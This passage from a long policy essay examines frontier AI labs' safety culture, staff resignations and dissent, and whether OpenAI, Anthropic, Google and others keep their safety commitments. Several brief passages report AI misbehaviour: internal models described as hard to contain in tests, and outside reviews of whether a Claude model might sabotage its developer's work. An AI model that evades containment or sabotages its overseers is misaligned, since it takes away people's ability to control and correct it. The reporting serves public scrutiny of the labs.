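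80,000 Hours advises lab employees to keep friends outside the company for this reason. That may be getting harder at Anthropic. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reported an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Amodei, the chief executive, leads staff with essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks to the whole company, according to a Washington Post article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026).

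### Leaving or speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice facing an unhappy employee in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who think an organisation is getting worse can leave it (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them try voice for longer. Managers listen more carefully to someone who might leave, but once she has left, she can no longer argue in meetings. Hirschman also wrote about American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War but didn't resign. Their colleagues got used to their objections and carried on as before.

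A worried employee at a lab risks the same treatment. One reader of Ellen's post suggested that she might be better off outside the safety team, because colleagues expect a safety researcher to talk about extinction and would take more notice if an ordinary engineer did. The reader thought this could even justify taking a capabilities job. On the table's numbers, it does so only if the lab would almost certainly have filled the post anyway.

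If the most worried people leave an organisation first, those who remain are less worried on average. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky called this "evaporative cooling" in 2007, because a liquid cools when its fastest molecules escape. If five people on a team of ten put the chance of catastrophe at 5%, three at 20% and two at 50%, the average is 18.5%. If the two most worried people resign, it falls to about 10.6%, although nobody has changed their mind. The three people at 20% are now the most worried on the team, and they may start to wonder whether they are exaggerating.

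This is a good reason for worried people not to resign casually, but it can't be a reason to stay whatever happens, because a lab could then ignore them without consequence. It also assumes that people who leave stop influencing those who stay, when a public resignation can increase that influence.

### Should lab researchers publicly call for a ban?

Some advocates want employees to stay and speak out much more. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance* (2025), Ishual (the pen name of Samuel Buteau) and Bagiński asked people who had joined labs to reduce the risk of extinction, and who would prefer a ban on AGI to the present race, to say so in public. They also asked them to explain that a saner world would agree not to build such systems until someone knew how to do it safely. They said that employees who wanted to protect their standing could leave out the word "insane".

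Several lab employees replied in the comments on *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, and some of them didn't want a ban. One who worked on capabilities at OpenAI thought a general ban would deprive people of AI's benefits, but would happily support one limited to dangerous superintelligence. The proposal doesn't require anything of people with these views, but their disagreement means that a lab's safety-minded staff could never all take the same public position.

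A Google DeepMind researcher objected on more practical grounds, thinking that a ban was politically unlikely and that a public call for one would either go unnoticed or annoy people at the lab whose cooperation was useful. A company might also stop letting an employee who made such a call give interviews. The researcher would be "pretty shocked" if more than 50 lab employees signed up, and recommended writing persuasive internal memos.

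A supporter of the proposal replied that politicians don't know whether the labs take the danger seriously. They have heard executives say that AI is risky, but they have seldom heard an employee say that she would like the government to stop every lab, including her own, and that she works there only because the others won't stop. The supporter thought that if even a dozen respected people at one lab said this, it could become easier for others to say. The supporter also thought that a researcher whose company punished her for mentioning it in passing should resign and say why.

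The July 2026 statement *Pacing the Frontier* is a partial test of this dispute. Far more than 50 lab employees signed it, though it doesn't ask for a ban. Large numbers of lab employees will evidently sign a public statement if its request is moderate, but the DeepMind researcher may still be right about a ban.

One Anthropic employee who worked on capabilities already met the proposal's demand. In the same comments, this person called the world's approach to AI "incredibly reckless", said that a moratorium lasting decades would be an improvement, and reported saying such things at work without much social cost. The employee would probably quit if many people at other labs felt the same way, but doubted that those people would act on it. Public statements could help, because employees can't coordinate with people at other labs without knowing their views.

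Carlsmith's essay also comes close to what Ishual and Bagiński wanted. He wrote that a wiser world would not allow any company to build superintelligence, and said in the comments that he supported the right kind of global prohibition. Before joining Anthropic, he agreed with the company that he could write freely about AI if he made clear that he spoke only for himself, and that he needed approval only for writing about his work there. Other applicants could ask for the same terms, though a lab may be less willing to grant them to someone it is less eager to hire.

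### What happened when staff objected

In spring 2024 several senior members of OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling future AI, resigned and cited a lack of support. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power and reportedly did not deliver it. The company then dissolved the team and, after a public outcry, ended its non-disparagement agreements for departing staff. For safety research inside OpenAI, this looks like Hirschman's bad case, in which the people most likely to complain had left and the company had less reason to keep its promise.

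Some former OpenAI employees have gained influence outside the company. 80,000 Hours' *What should you do next?* mentions Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. Both probably learned things at OpenAI that made them more useful elsewhere, which is an argument for working at a lab for a few years and then leaving.

The most public resignation came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, 27, left Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training a model). He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought their safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the companies, though he did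 not call it fake. He also thought private firms shouldn't be making this decision alone.

*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before his shares there would have vested. He still held shares in OpenAI. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to compete, but that he worried about what a race would lead to later. His resignation is therefore evidence of how an insider judged the danger, not of misconduct at Anthropic.

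Coxon's post got more than 115 million views. Hubinger replied publicly the next day that Coxon was right and that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. Coxon's exit made a senior colleague more outspoken about the risk, at least in public, which is the opposite of evaporative cooling.

Amodei's response was less direct. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), Nate Soares, a critic of the labs who posts as So8res, describes a television interview later that month in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares writes that Amodei changed the subject and insisted that Coxon's concerns weren't primarily about Anthropic. Coxon rejected that description almost immediately.

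The four lab leaders endorsed slower development four days after Coxon's post. The resignation may have helped prompt them, but they already had strong reasons to say something after the Hugging Face attack and the employees' statement in July.

In November, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cited more than two dozen anonymous sources familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some employees thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several felt that executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were. The sources can't show what share of the staff holds these views, but the companies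 didn't dismiss the concerns in their replies.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even to its own detriment, and pointed to delays in pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. These are more substantial than expressions of concern, but neither company said employees' objections had caused them. The clearest link between dissent and a concession concerns OpenAI's political activities rather than safety. 80,000 Hours reports that staff objected to those activities, publicly and privately, and that OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments.

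The people Mills spoke to were also debating whether labs should stop releasing their most powerful models and use them only internally. If that happens, almost no one but employees will know what those models can do. An additional safety advocate on staff would then be more valuable, as long as she could tell outsiders what she had seen. 80,000 Hours already warns lab employees that their influence "may disappear soon". One likely reason is that AI is taking over more of the labs' research, and resignations matter less to a lab that needs fewer researchers.

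## Do frontier labs keep their safety commitments?

The leading labs have mostly kept their promises to publish material such as safety frameworks and test results. They have a worse record on promises that could delay a model, because several labs have weakened those promises before having to act on them. For many other commitments, outsiders can't tell whether the lab has complied, because the wording is vague or the only evidence comes from the lab itself.

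### The White House promises

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their own models for dangerous behaviour by attacking them (red-teaming), share information about risks, protect their model weights and reward outsiders who report flaws. The other four commitments covered labelling AI-generated content, reporting publicly on what models can do, researching risks to society, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

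*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, based on the wording of the eight commitments. The promise about risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances AI safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. A company scored 1 on an indicator if documents it had published itself by 31 December 2024 showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis didn't count, so each company had a lot of control over its own score.

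The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple scored lowest at 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon) took the top six places, and each scored at least 60%. Companies that signed earlier tended to score higher.

The companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17%. This commitment had three indicators: cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. Eleven companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Cohere and Apple, scored zero on all three, so the other five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) must have averaged a little over 50%.

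A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public proof, not that a company broke its promise or left its weights unprotected. Security teams have good reasons not to describe their defences to potential thieves, and only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct. Wang and colleagues also note that a promise about weights makes little sense for signatories that mostly don't develop models.

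A company could score 1 by describing a safety team it would have employed anyway, and the researchers could not tell whether signing had changed anyone's behaviour. Some promises in the July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any already released, so a company with weaker models could reasonably think it had promised very little. In the September version, these promises covered models more powerful than the company's own best.

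OpenAI's top score is an example of what the method can miss. The computing power that OpenAI had promised its superalignment team was not one of the eight commitments, so the team's complaints had no effect on the score.

### The Seoul promises

The next round of promises was easier to check, because companies had to produce a document by a deadline. In May 2024 sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, and four more joined later. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and commit the company not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below them.

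When the deadline arrived, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reported that most of the original sixteen companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of the promise. The test was strict, since a company could publish a long framework and still fail because of one missing element.

Labs have a better record on the simpler question of whether they have published a framework at all. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published frameworks among the twenty signatories in December 2025. Most of the best-known labs had one by then. Two signatories, Mistral and China's Z.ai, still had not published one by June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

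It is much harder to find out whether companies follow the frameworks they publish. The index lists Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", and OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's as still in progress. But Anthropic's entry comes from the company's own answer to a survey, and the Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume official reports are truthful.

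Outsiders have checked a few parts of labs' safety work. Anthropic promises regular risk reports with some external review, and METR reviewed the section on automated research in the company's February 2026 report. In March, METR also reviewed a separate Anthropic report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. Anthropic has visibly kept these promises, but reviewing whether a company's argument about risk is sound is different from auditing whether its staff followed the rules.

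The promise to share information about risks is a more typical case. Members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to tell each other about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities, and the Forum reported in February 2026 that they had done so. It did not say which companies had shared what. They probably shared something useful, but outsiders can't tell whether it was one minor bug or everything important.

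### Why the scorecards disagree

For its index, the Future of Life Institute gave seven independent experts evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. They graded nine companies in six areas, deciding for themselves how to weigh the evidence. Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI, on the border between C and C+, and Google DeepMind, with a C. Meta got a D+, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai each got a D−, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got more than a D+ in existential safety, which includes plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

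*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed only written promises, scoring the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic again came first, but with only 34%. The median was 18%, and a company that copied every competitor's best practices would have scored 51%. A company with a low score has promised little, but it may still have kept every promise it made.

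| Scorecard | What it measures | Evidence up to | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Public proof that 16 companies kept their White House promises | December 2024 | OpenAI, 83% | Apple, 13% |
| The Midas Project | Whether 16 companies met every part of the Seoul promise | February 2025 | No ranking used here | No ranking used here |
| Stelling and colleagues | The content of 12 written frameworks | 2025 | Anthropic, 34% | Cohere, 8% |
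| METR | Which common elements 12 frameworks contain | December 2025 | No grades | No grades |
| Future of Life Institute | Experts' opinion of nine companies' safety practices | June 2026 | Anthropic, C+ | Mistral, F |

OpenAI can score 83% and also get a C because Wang and colleagues asked whether a company had published adequate proof of doing what it said in 2023, while the index's experts asked whether its practices in 2026 were good enough. The index also covers things that no company promised. For example, one indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which measures agreement with a campaign more than reliability.

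The Future of Life Institute campaigns on these questions. Its president, Max Tegmark, signed a statement in November 2026 that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" (Constantin 2026, *‘Not a safe AI company’*). But outside experts assigned the grades and put Anthropic first, so hostility to the company does not seem to have driven the ranking.

METR lists the second version of OpenAI's safety framework, from April 2025, among eight frameworks that contain conditions for halting the development of a model. The index's reviewers treated the same document as a retreat, because it lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards in response to what competitors release. OpenAI may do this only if it says so publicly, keeps its safeguards stronger than the competitor's, and judges that the overall risk of severe harm does not rise. Both descriptions are accurate, because the framework has a rule for stopping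 and also a way around part of it, and METR recorded only whether the rule was there.

Stelling and colleagues found this kind of flexibility in most frameworks. Companies often write that they "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, or will take it "as appropriate", and they often don't make clear who makes the final decision. A company that has promised to consider a pause can keep that promise just by discussing one. This is a large part of why nobody has produced a convincing compliance rate for safety frameworks.

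### Promises to stop

A pledge to stop is the most important part of a safety framework and the hardest to keep. The Future of Life Institute concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came too close to a danger threshold. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that this voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had created a durable replacement.

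Anthropic's retreat attracted the most criticism, partly because Anthropic had made the clearest promise. The third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, separates what Anthropic will do on its own from what it recommends for the industry. The policy now treats pausing when protections are inadequate mainly as an industry recommendation.

By April 2026 the policy still contained some firm commitments. Anthropic said it would maintain or improve its existing protections against people using its models to make known chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and would publish a risk report every three to six months. But when deciding whether to go ahead with a model, it may now consider how its risks and protections compare with those of competitors. If that comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints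 some of the directors, must explicitly approve the decision.

Constantin reported that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) accused Anthropic in November 2026 of dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers would set the pace. One of the index's reviewers wrote that the change had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the Future of Life Institute advised the company to reverse it.

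Anthropic's argument may support a different policy, but it is a weak justification for abandoning a promise the company had already made. Competitors were already racing when it made the promise in 2023, and a unilateral commitment is meant to apply even if nobody else stops. In Anthropic's favour, it published and explained the change. CAIS accuses it of withdrawing the promise, which is less serious than secretly training a model in breach of it.

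A company that revises a promise before it applies will pass any test based on the current text, so simple compliance scores are misleading for pledges to stop. Some revision is reasonable, since the people who wrote the first thresholds were guessing about models that did not yet exist. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies publish a log of changes with a justification for each, because outsiders otherwise can't easily distinguish honest adaptation from backsliding. State laws now require large labs to publish a framework and comply with it, but the same problem remains if a lab can lower its own standard first.

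Under the Seoul commitments, companies agree not to develop or deploy a model at all if they can't keep its risks below their thresholds, whatever their competitors do. Anthropic's current policy is hard to reconcile with that, and so is any other framework that lets a company relax its safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. Yet the index's table on Seoul lists Anthropic's framework as published and substantially implemented. An auditor who checked whether the framework meets the substance of the commitment would probably rate it lower.

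Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who served on the index's panel, went further, telling the Future of Life Institute that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This overstates the frameworks, which allow companies to proceed when competitors pose similar risks but don't require them to. OpenAI, one of the four companies that weakened their pledges, paused some of its training in August 2026.

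Anthropic has also kept to a limit when doing so cost it money. According to the Future of Life Institute's index, it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The institute also criticises Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for gradually reversing earlier bans on military use. So Anthropic held to a narrower limit after giving up a broader one, which is fairly similar to what it did with its safety framework.

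### OpenAI's 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. This looks like a good commitment for outsiders to check, because it contains a number and a deadline.

The superalignment team reportedly never got that share. In May 2024, anonymous sources told Fortune that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, said publicly that his team had been struggling to get the computing power it needed. That summer, OpenAI told US senators that the pledge had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team's.

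The original announcement partly supports this, since OpenAI wrote that it expected many teams to contribute. But the announcement was about aligning superintelligence, and "safety" is much broader. A company could count as safety the computing power it uses to filter abusive messages from its chatbot, which is worthwhile but has little to do with controlling an AI smarter than people.

OpenAI's 20% pledge was also smaller than it sounds. It promised a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by July 2023, spread over four years, and labs have expanded enormously since then. If OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the pledge would amount to 2% of the new total. Many people who heard "20%" probably imagined a fifth of everything OpenAI would ever use.

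OpenAI very likely failed to give the superalignment team what it had been led to expect. It is harder to establish whether the company broke the pledge as written. The four years don't end until July 2027, and outsiders can't easily check the pledge unless OpenAI publishes how much computing power it had in 2023, how much it has since used for alignment, and what it counts as alignment.

### A longer list of complaints about Anthropic

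Before the February 2026 change, one critic had compiled a long list of promises that Anthropic's leaders had allegedly abandoned. The accusations vary a lot in strength, mainly because some concern published documents and others private conversations.

The most famous accusation is that Dario Amodei privately assured people that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. At least two early investors reportedly came away believing that it would release only models weaker than the best available. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which it said advanced the frontier, and later releases have often done so too.

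Some Anthropic employees have replied that this was never an explicit commitment, only a description of the company's strategy at the time, and that strategies change. That is plausible, and it fits with Zarkesh's account of how opinion inside Anthropic shifted. Critics answer that if a major investor misunderstood something this important, Anthropic's leaders should at least have corrected him. They have a point, but without a record of what Amodei said, nobody can show that he broke a promise, which is a good reason for advocates to get assurances in writing.

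The list is stronger where it compares versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, because readers can check these charges against the published texts. The first version sorted models into safety levels and committed Anthropic to defining each level before training models at the level below. According to the critic, the company later removed this commitment, along with some planning for pauses and some protections against insider threats, without clearly admitting that it had weakened the policy. Anthropic can reasonably say that it needed to revise an early draft of a new kind of policy, but that would not explain a failure to be open about what it removed.

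Anthropic said in 2023 that it should act as though safety might turn out to be extremely hard, unless it had good evidence otherwise. The critic also objected that the company had never said what evidence would make it sound the alarm. Anthropic has since partly answered this objection. By June 2026 it had publicly endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development if well-resourced competitors in several countries did the same under verifiable terms. The Future of Life Institute points out that the proposal did not define what would trigger a pause or who would judge whether the conditions had been met.

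The list as a whole is good evidence that Anthropic's promises have weakened as the company has grown. It is less convincing evidence that Anthropic's leaders never meant them, since people who sincerely intended to stay behind the frontier in 2022 could have changed their minds once they were running a large company.

### What happened in the chemical industry

Other industries have made safety promises with no penalty for breaking them, and researchers have had longer to measure the results. America's Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in the late 1980s, a few years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. Members agreed to follow codes of practice on pollution and safety, but in its early years the programme had no outside audits and no real punishment for companies that ignored the codes.

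*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, with other American chemical companies. It used the government's register of toxic releases, to which plants had to report by law whether or not their owners were members. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members reduced their pollution more slowly than non-members did.

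According to the paper, some companies seem to have joined the programme for its good name without making much effort. The comparison with AI has limits, since there are far fewer frontier labs than chemical companies, they attract more scrutiny, and some of their staff care intensely about safety. A chemical plant's emissions are also much easier to measure than the chance that an AI model will cause a catastrophe.

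Even so, King and Lenox had data on results that companies inside and outside Responsible Care were legally required to report. Nobody scoring AI companies has had such data yet, and the AI scorecards rely heavily on documents that the companies choose to publish. If researchers had scored chemical companies that way in the 1990s, the members of Responsible Care would probably have come out ahead.

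## Do safety commitments follow public pressure, or protect reputations?

Chemical companies could join Responsible Care for its good name and carry on polluting. A reputational response is a promise or gesture meant mainly to protect a company's image, with little change in conduct. Frontier labs might make safety promises for the same reason, but three other explanations are common. A lab's leaders may believe the danger is real and want to act on it (conviction). Critics may have made the old behaviour too expensive to continue (pressure that changes conduct). Or the lab may hope that a voluntary promise will persuade legislators and prosecutors to leave it alone (heading off regulation).

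These explanations predict different things about a promise.

| Explanation | Timing | Precision | Cost to the lab | Later compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Any time, often after new evidence of danger | Precise, because the leaders want to bind the company | Can be high | Continues when nobody is watching |
| Pressure that changes conduct | Soon after critics press | Matches what the critics asked for | As high as the critics can force it | Lasts while critics can still hurt the company |
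| Reputational response | Soon after bad publicity | Vague, or about something easier | Low | Fades with the publicity |
| Heading off regulation | When a law or lawsuit looks likely | Precise enough to make the law look unnecessary | Less than the law would cost | Lasts as long as the threat |

Conviction and pressure can both motivate the same promise. A chief executive may have wanted to delay a model for months, but managed it only after a scandal weakened the colleagues who objected. Outsiders can therefore infer little from timing alone. A promise made a week after a scandal fits every row of the table, since a scandal can also convince executives that they were wrong about the danger.

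### When is a promise worth keeping?

A simple model helps to separate making a promise from keeping it. A company makes a promise when it expects to gain more in reputation than the promise will cost. It keeps the promise when

chance of being caught × penalty > cost of compliance

Suppose, using invented numbers, that compliance costs a company 10 and a company caught breaking its promise loses 100 in customers, staff and political goodwill.

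| Chance of being caught | Expected penalty | Cost of compliance | What the company does | Reputation gain needed to make the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 10 | Breaks the promise | More than 5 |
| 30% | 30 | 10 | Keeps the promise | More than 10 |

The company starts keeping its promises once the chance of being caught breaking them reaches 10%. Better detection also raises the reputation gain a company needs before it will make a promise at all. A company that expects to gain 7 in reputation will make a promise it doesn't intend to keep when the chance of detection is 5%, and no promise when it is 30%. So advocates who improve outside checking should expect labs to promise less, and shouldn't conclude from this that the checking has failed.

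The model represents conviction as the value that leaders place on behaving safely. If they value it at 6, the company keeps its promise even when the chance of detection is only 5%, because the expected loss from exposure (5) plus the value of behaving safely (6) is more than the gain from breaking the promise (10). Neither the fear of exposure nor the leaders' conviction would be enough alone.

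A company can also avoid keeping a promise by publicly rewriting it. If it would lose 8 from criticism of the rewrite but spend 10 on compliance, it will rewrite the promise, however good the detection of breaches is. Anthropic's February 2026 change to its Responsible Scaling Policy looks more like a public rewrite than a secret breach.

### Two reversals at OpenAI

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred anyone who signed from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said the shares he expected to lose were about 85% of his family's net worth.

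The journalist Kelsey Piper described the terms in Vox on 17 May. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, that the clause should not have existed, and that he hadn't known about it. He offered to help any former employee who was worried. On 22 May Piper published company documents that contained such clauses. Altman and other executives had signed some of the documents. Within two days OpenAI was telling former employees that it would not cancel their shares and that it released them from the non-disparagement terms, unless the obligation was mutual.

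This is about as close as public evidence gets to showing that pressure changed a lab's conduct. Critics made a specific demand, OpenAI met most of it within a week, and former employees could check the letters they received. The general release came only after the second article, when Altman's explanation had started to look weak. Secrecy had made the terms unlikely to be discovered until Piper's documents exposed them.

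OpenAI may also have had other reasons to drop the terms. The two leaders of the superalignment team had just resigned, and current employees had reason to worry about their own shares. American securities rules forbid agreements that stop people from reporting violations to the regulator, so OpenAI's lawyers may have wanted the terms gone anyway. Altman said the company had already begun fixing its exit paperwork the month before. These factors could explain why OpenAI eventually dropped the terms, but they don't explain very well why it acted so quickly.

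The change also seems to have lasted. OpenAI later published its policy for employees who want to raise concerns. That July, after a public complaint about similar agreements at Anthropic, an Anthropic co-founder said the company would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

OpenAI's second reversal involved far more money. In September 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI planned to turn its business into a for-profit company that its non-profit board would no longer control, and OpenAI confirmed the outline of the plan that December. Investors wanted the change. SoftBank, which led a funding round of up to $40 billion in 2025, could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year.

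Many people and groups opposed the plan. Elon Musk sued, and twelve former employees filed a brief in his case. Californian charities petitioned the state's attorney general. In April 2025 a group that included former employees and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton published an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general.

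Conviction explains this decision poorly, because OpenAI's leaders had publicly argued for the opposite arrangement only a few months earlier. The attorneys general probably mattered most, because they oversee charities' assets and could have gone to court to block the restructuring, which put billions of dollars at risk. The open letter was addressed to these two officials and gave them legal arguments and evidence of public interest. So the case supports both explanations, public pressure and a wish to head off legal action.

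How much the critics won is less clear. When OpenAI completed a revised restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit kept the right to appoint the company's directors and got a stake of about 26%. But the new structure removed the caps on investors' profits, and nearly all the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board. They may be reluctant to use their formal power over the company when that means overruling their own decisions.

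### Google's late report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a safety report. It had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, and had signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. Google described the release as experimental. TechCrunch wrote about the missing report on 3 April. On 16 April Google published a six-page document that outside experts said lacked detail, and it published a fuller version at the end of April.

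On 29 August, sixty British lawmakers accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, in a letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted Google to count a model as deployed once the public could use it, publish the model's safety evaluation by then, and name its outside testers. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined Gemini 2.5.

The letter came four months after the report, so it can't have caused the report, but it might have improved Google's later habits. Google published safety information for Gemini 3 Pro when it released the model in November 2025, as the lawmakers had asked. But it had also published a document for Gemini 2.5 Deep Think on the day of that model's release at the start of August, before the letter, so it had probably begun to change already. The April press coverage, PauseAI's earlier protest and Google's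 own safety staff are all possible reasons, or the documents may simply have been ready on time.

Anyone can see that a report is missing, so the problem in this case was the penalty rather than detection. If keeping a promise costs a company 10 and breaking it costs only 5, the company will break it even if everyone notices. Google doesn't seem to have lost any significant business over the delay.

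### A demand that every lab refused

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio. No frontier lab announced a pause, and Musk launched xAI that July.

The letter attracted far more attention than Piper's articles did, but meeting its demand would have required a far greater sacrifice. Any lab that paused alone would have lost ground to the others, while a lab that ignored the letter faced some criticism that its rivals would share. Altman did say in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but OpenAI gave no sign that the letter had affected its schedule.

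In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a different reason for the refusal. He thinks the proposal made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not have done much with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so he compares studying them for signs of future danger to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now wants to slow down because researchers can learn much more from current models.

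That position is coherent, and it would explain why three years of campaigning for a pause had so little effect on him. It also suits Anthropic's changed circumstances. In 2023 Anthropic was behind OpenAI and needed to catch up. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026 Anthropic was winning the race. A universal slowdown would help preserve that lead, and Amodei's essay promotes coordinated pacing partly as a way to gain time without giving up commercial advantage.

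### What Anthropic and its employees actually promised

The word "pacing" became popular in July 2026 with the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier*. The statement asks only for tools that would make a slowdown possible, and it commits no company to anything. One signatory, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like labs to start designing such tools voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Some coverage made the statement sound stronger than it was. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a CNN story, reported that staff had urged the US government to slow AI development so that safety measures could catch up.

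Amodei borrowed the statement's phrase for his 12 September essay. The essay went further by calling for a slower pace now, but its three steps vary widely in how firmly they bind Anthropic.

| Date | Document | What Anthropic took on | What it asked of others |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | The employees' statement | Nothing | US support for tools to pace AI development |
| 12 September 2026 | Amodei's first essay | Employee-like access for outside evaluators | Common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress in democracies, then talks with authoritarian governments |
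| 30 November 2026 | Amodei's second essay | A 14-day waiting period, as an experiment | A law with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, mandatory testing and power to block dangerous models |

In September Anthropic promised to give evaluators access, but not to train its models more slowly. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outsiders to confirm that they had done so. People who read only the headlines could easily have thought that Anthropic had agreed to slow down on its own.

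Anthropic acted quickly on the promise it did make. On 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it had started giving a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the consulting firm Accenture.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under METR's earlier terms. They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report from August, and the company could have vetoed publication. It didn't, and it made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first assessment under the new terms, came out on 5 November. It says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.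 Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers speed up.

Readers therefore saw everything METR wrote in the first review, but much less of the evidence behind the second. That doesn't make the new arrangement worse, because evaluators who see more secrets will have more to leave out. METR could also state its main conclusions about risk freely and disclose whether they depended on redacted material. But the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR found hard to interpret.

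### The November measures

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) added measures that affect the speed of Anthropic's own work. After training any model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research that would improve later models. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also reports that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 employees were moving to safety work.

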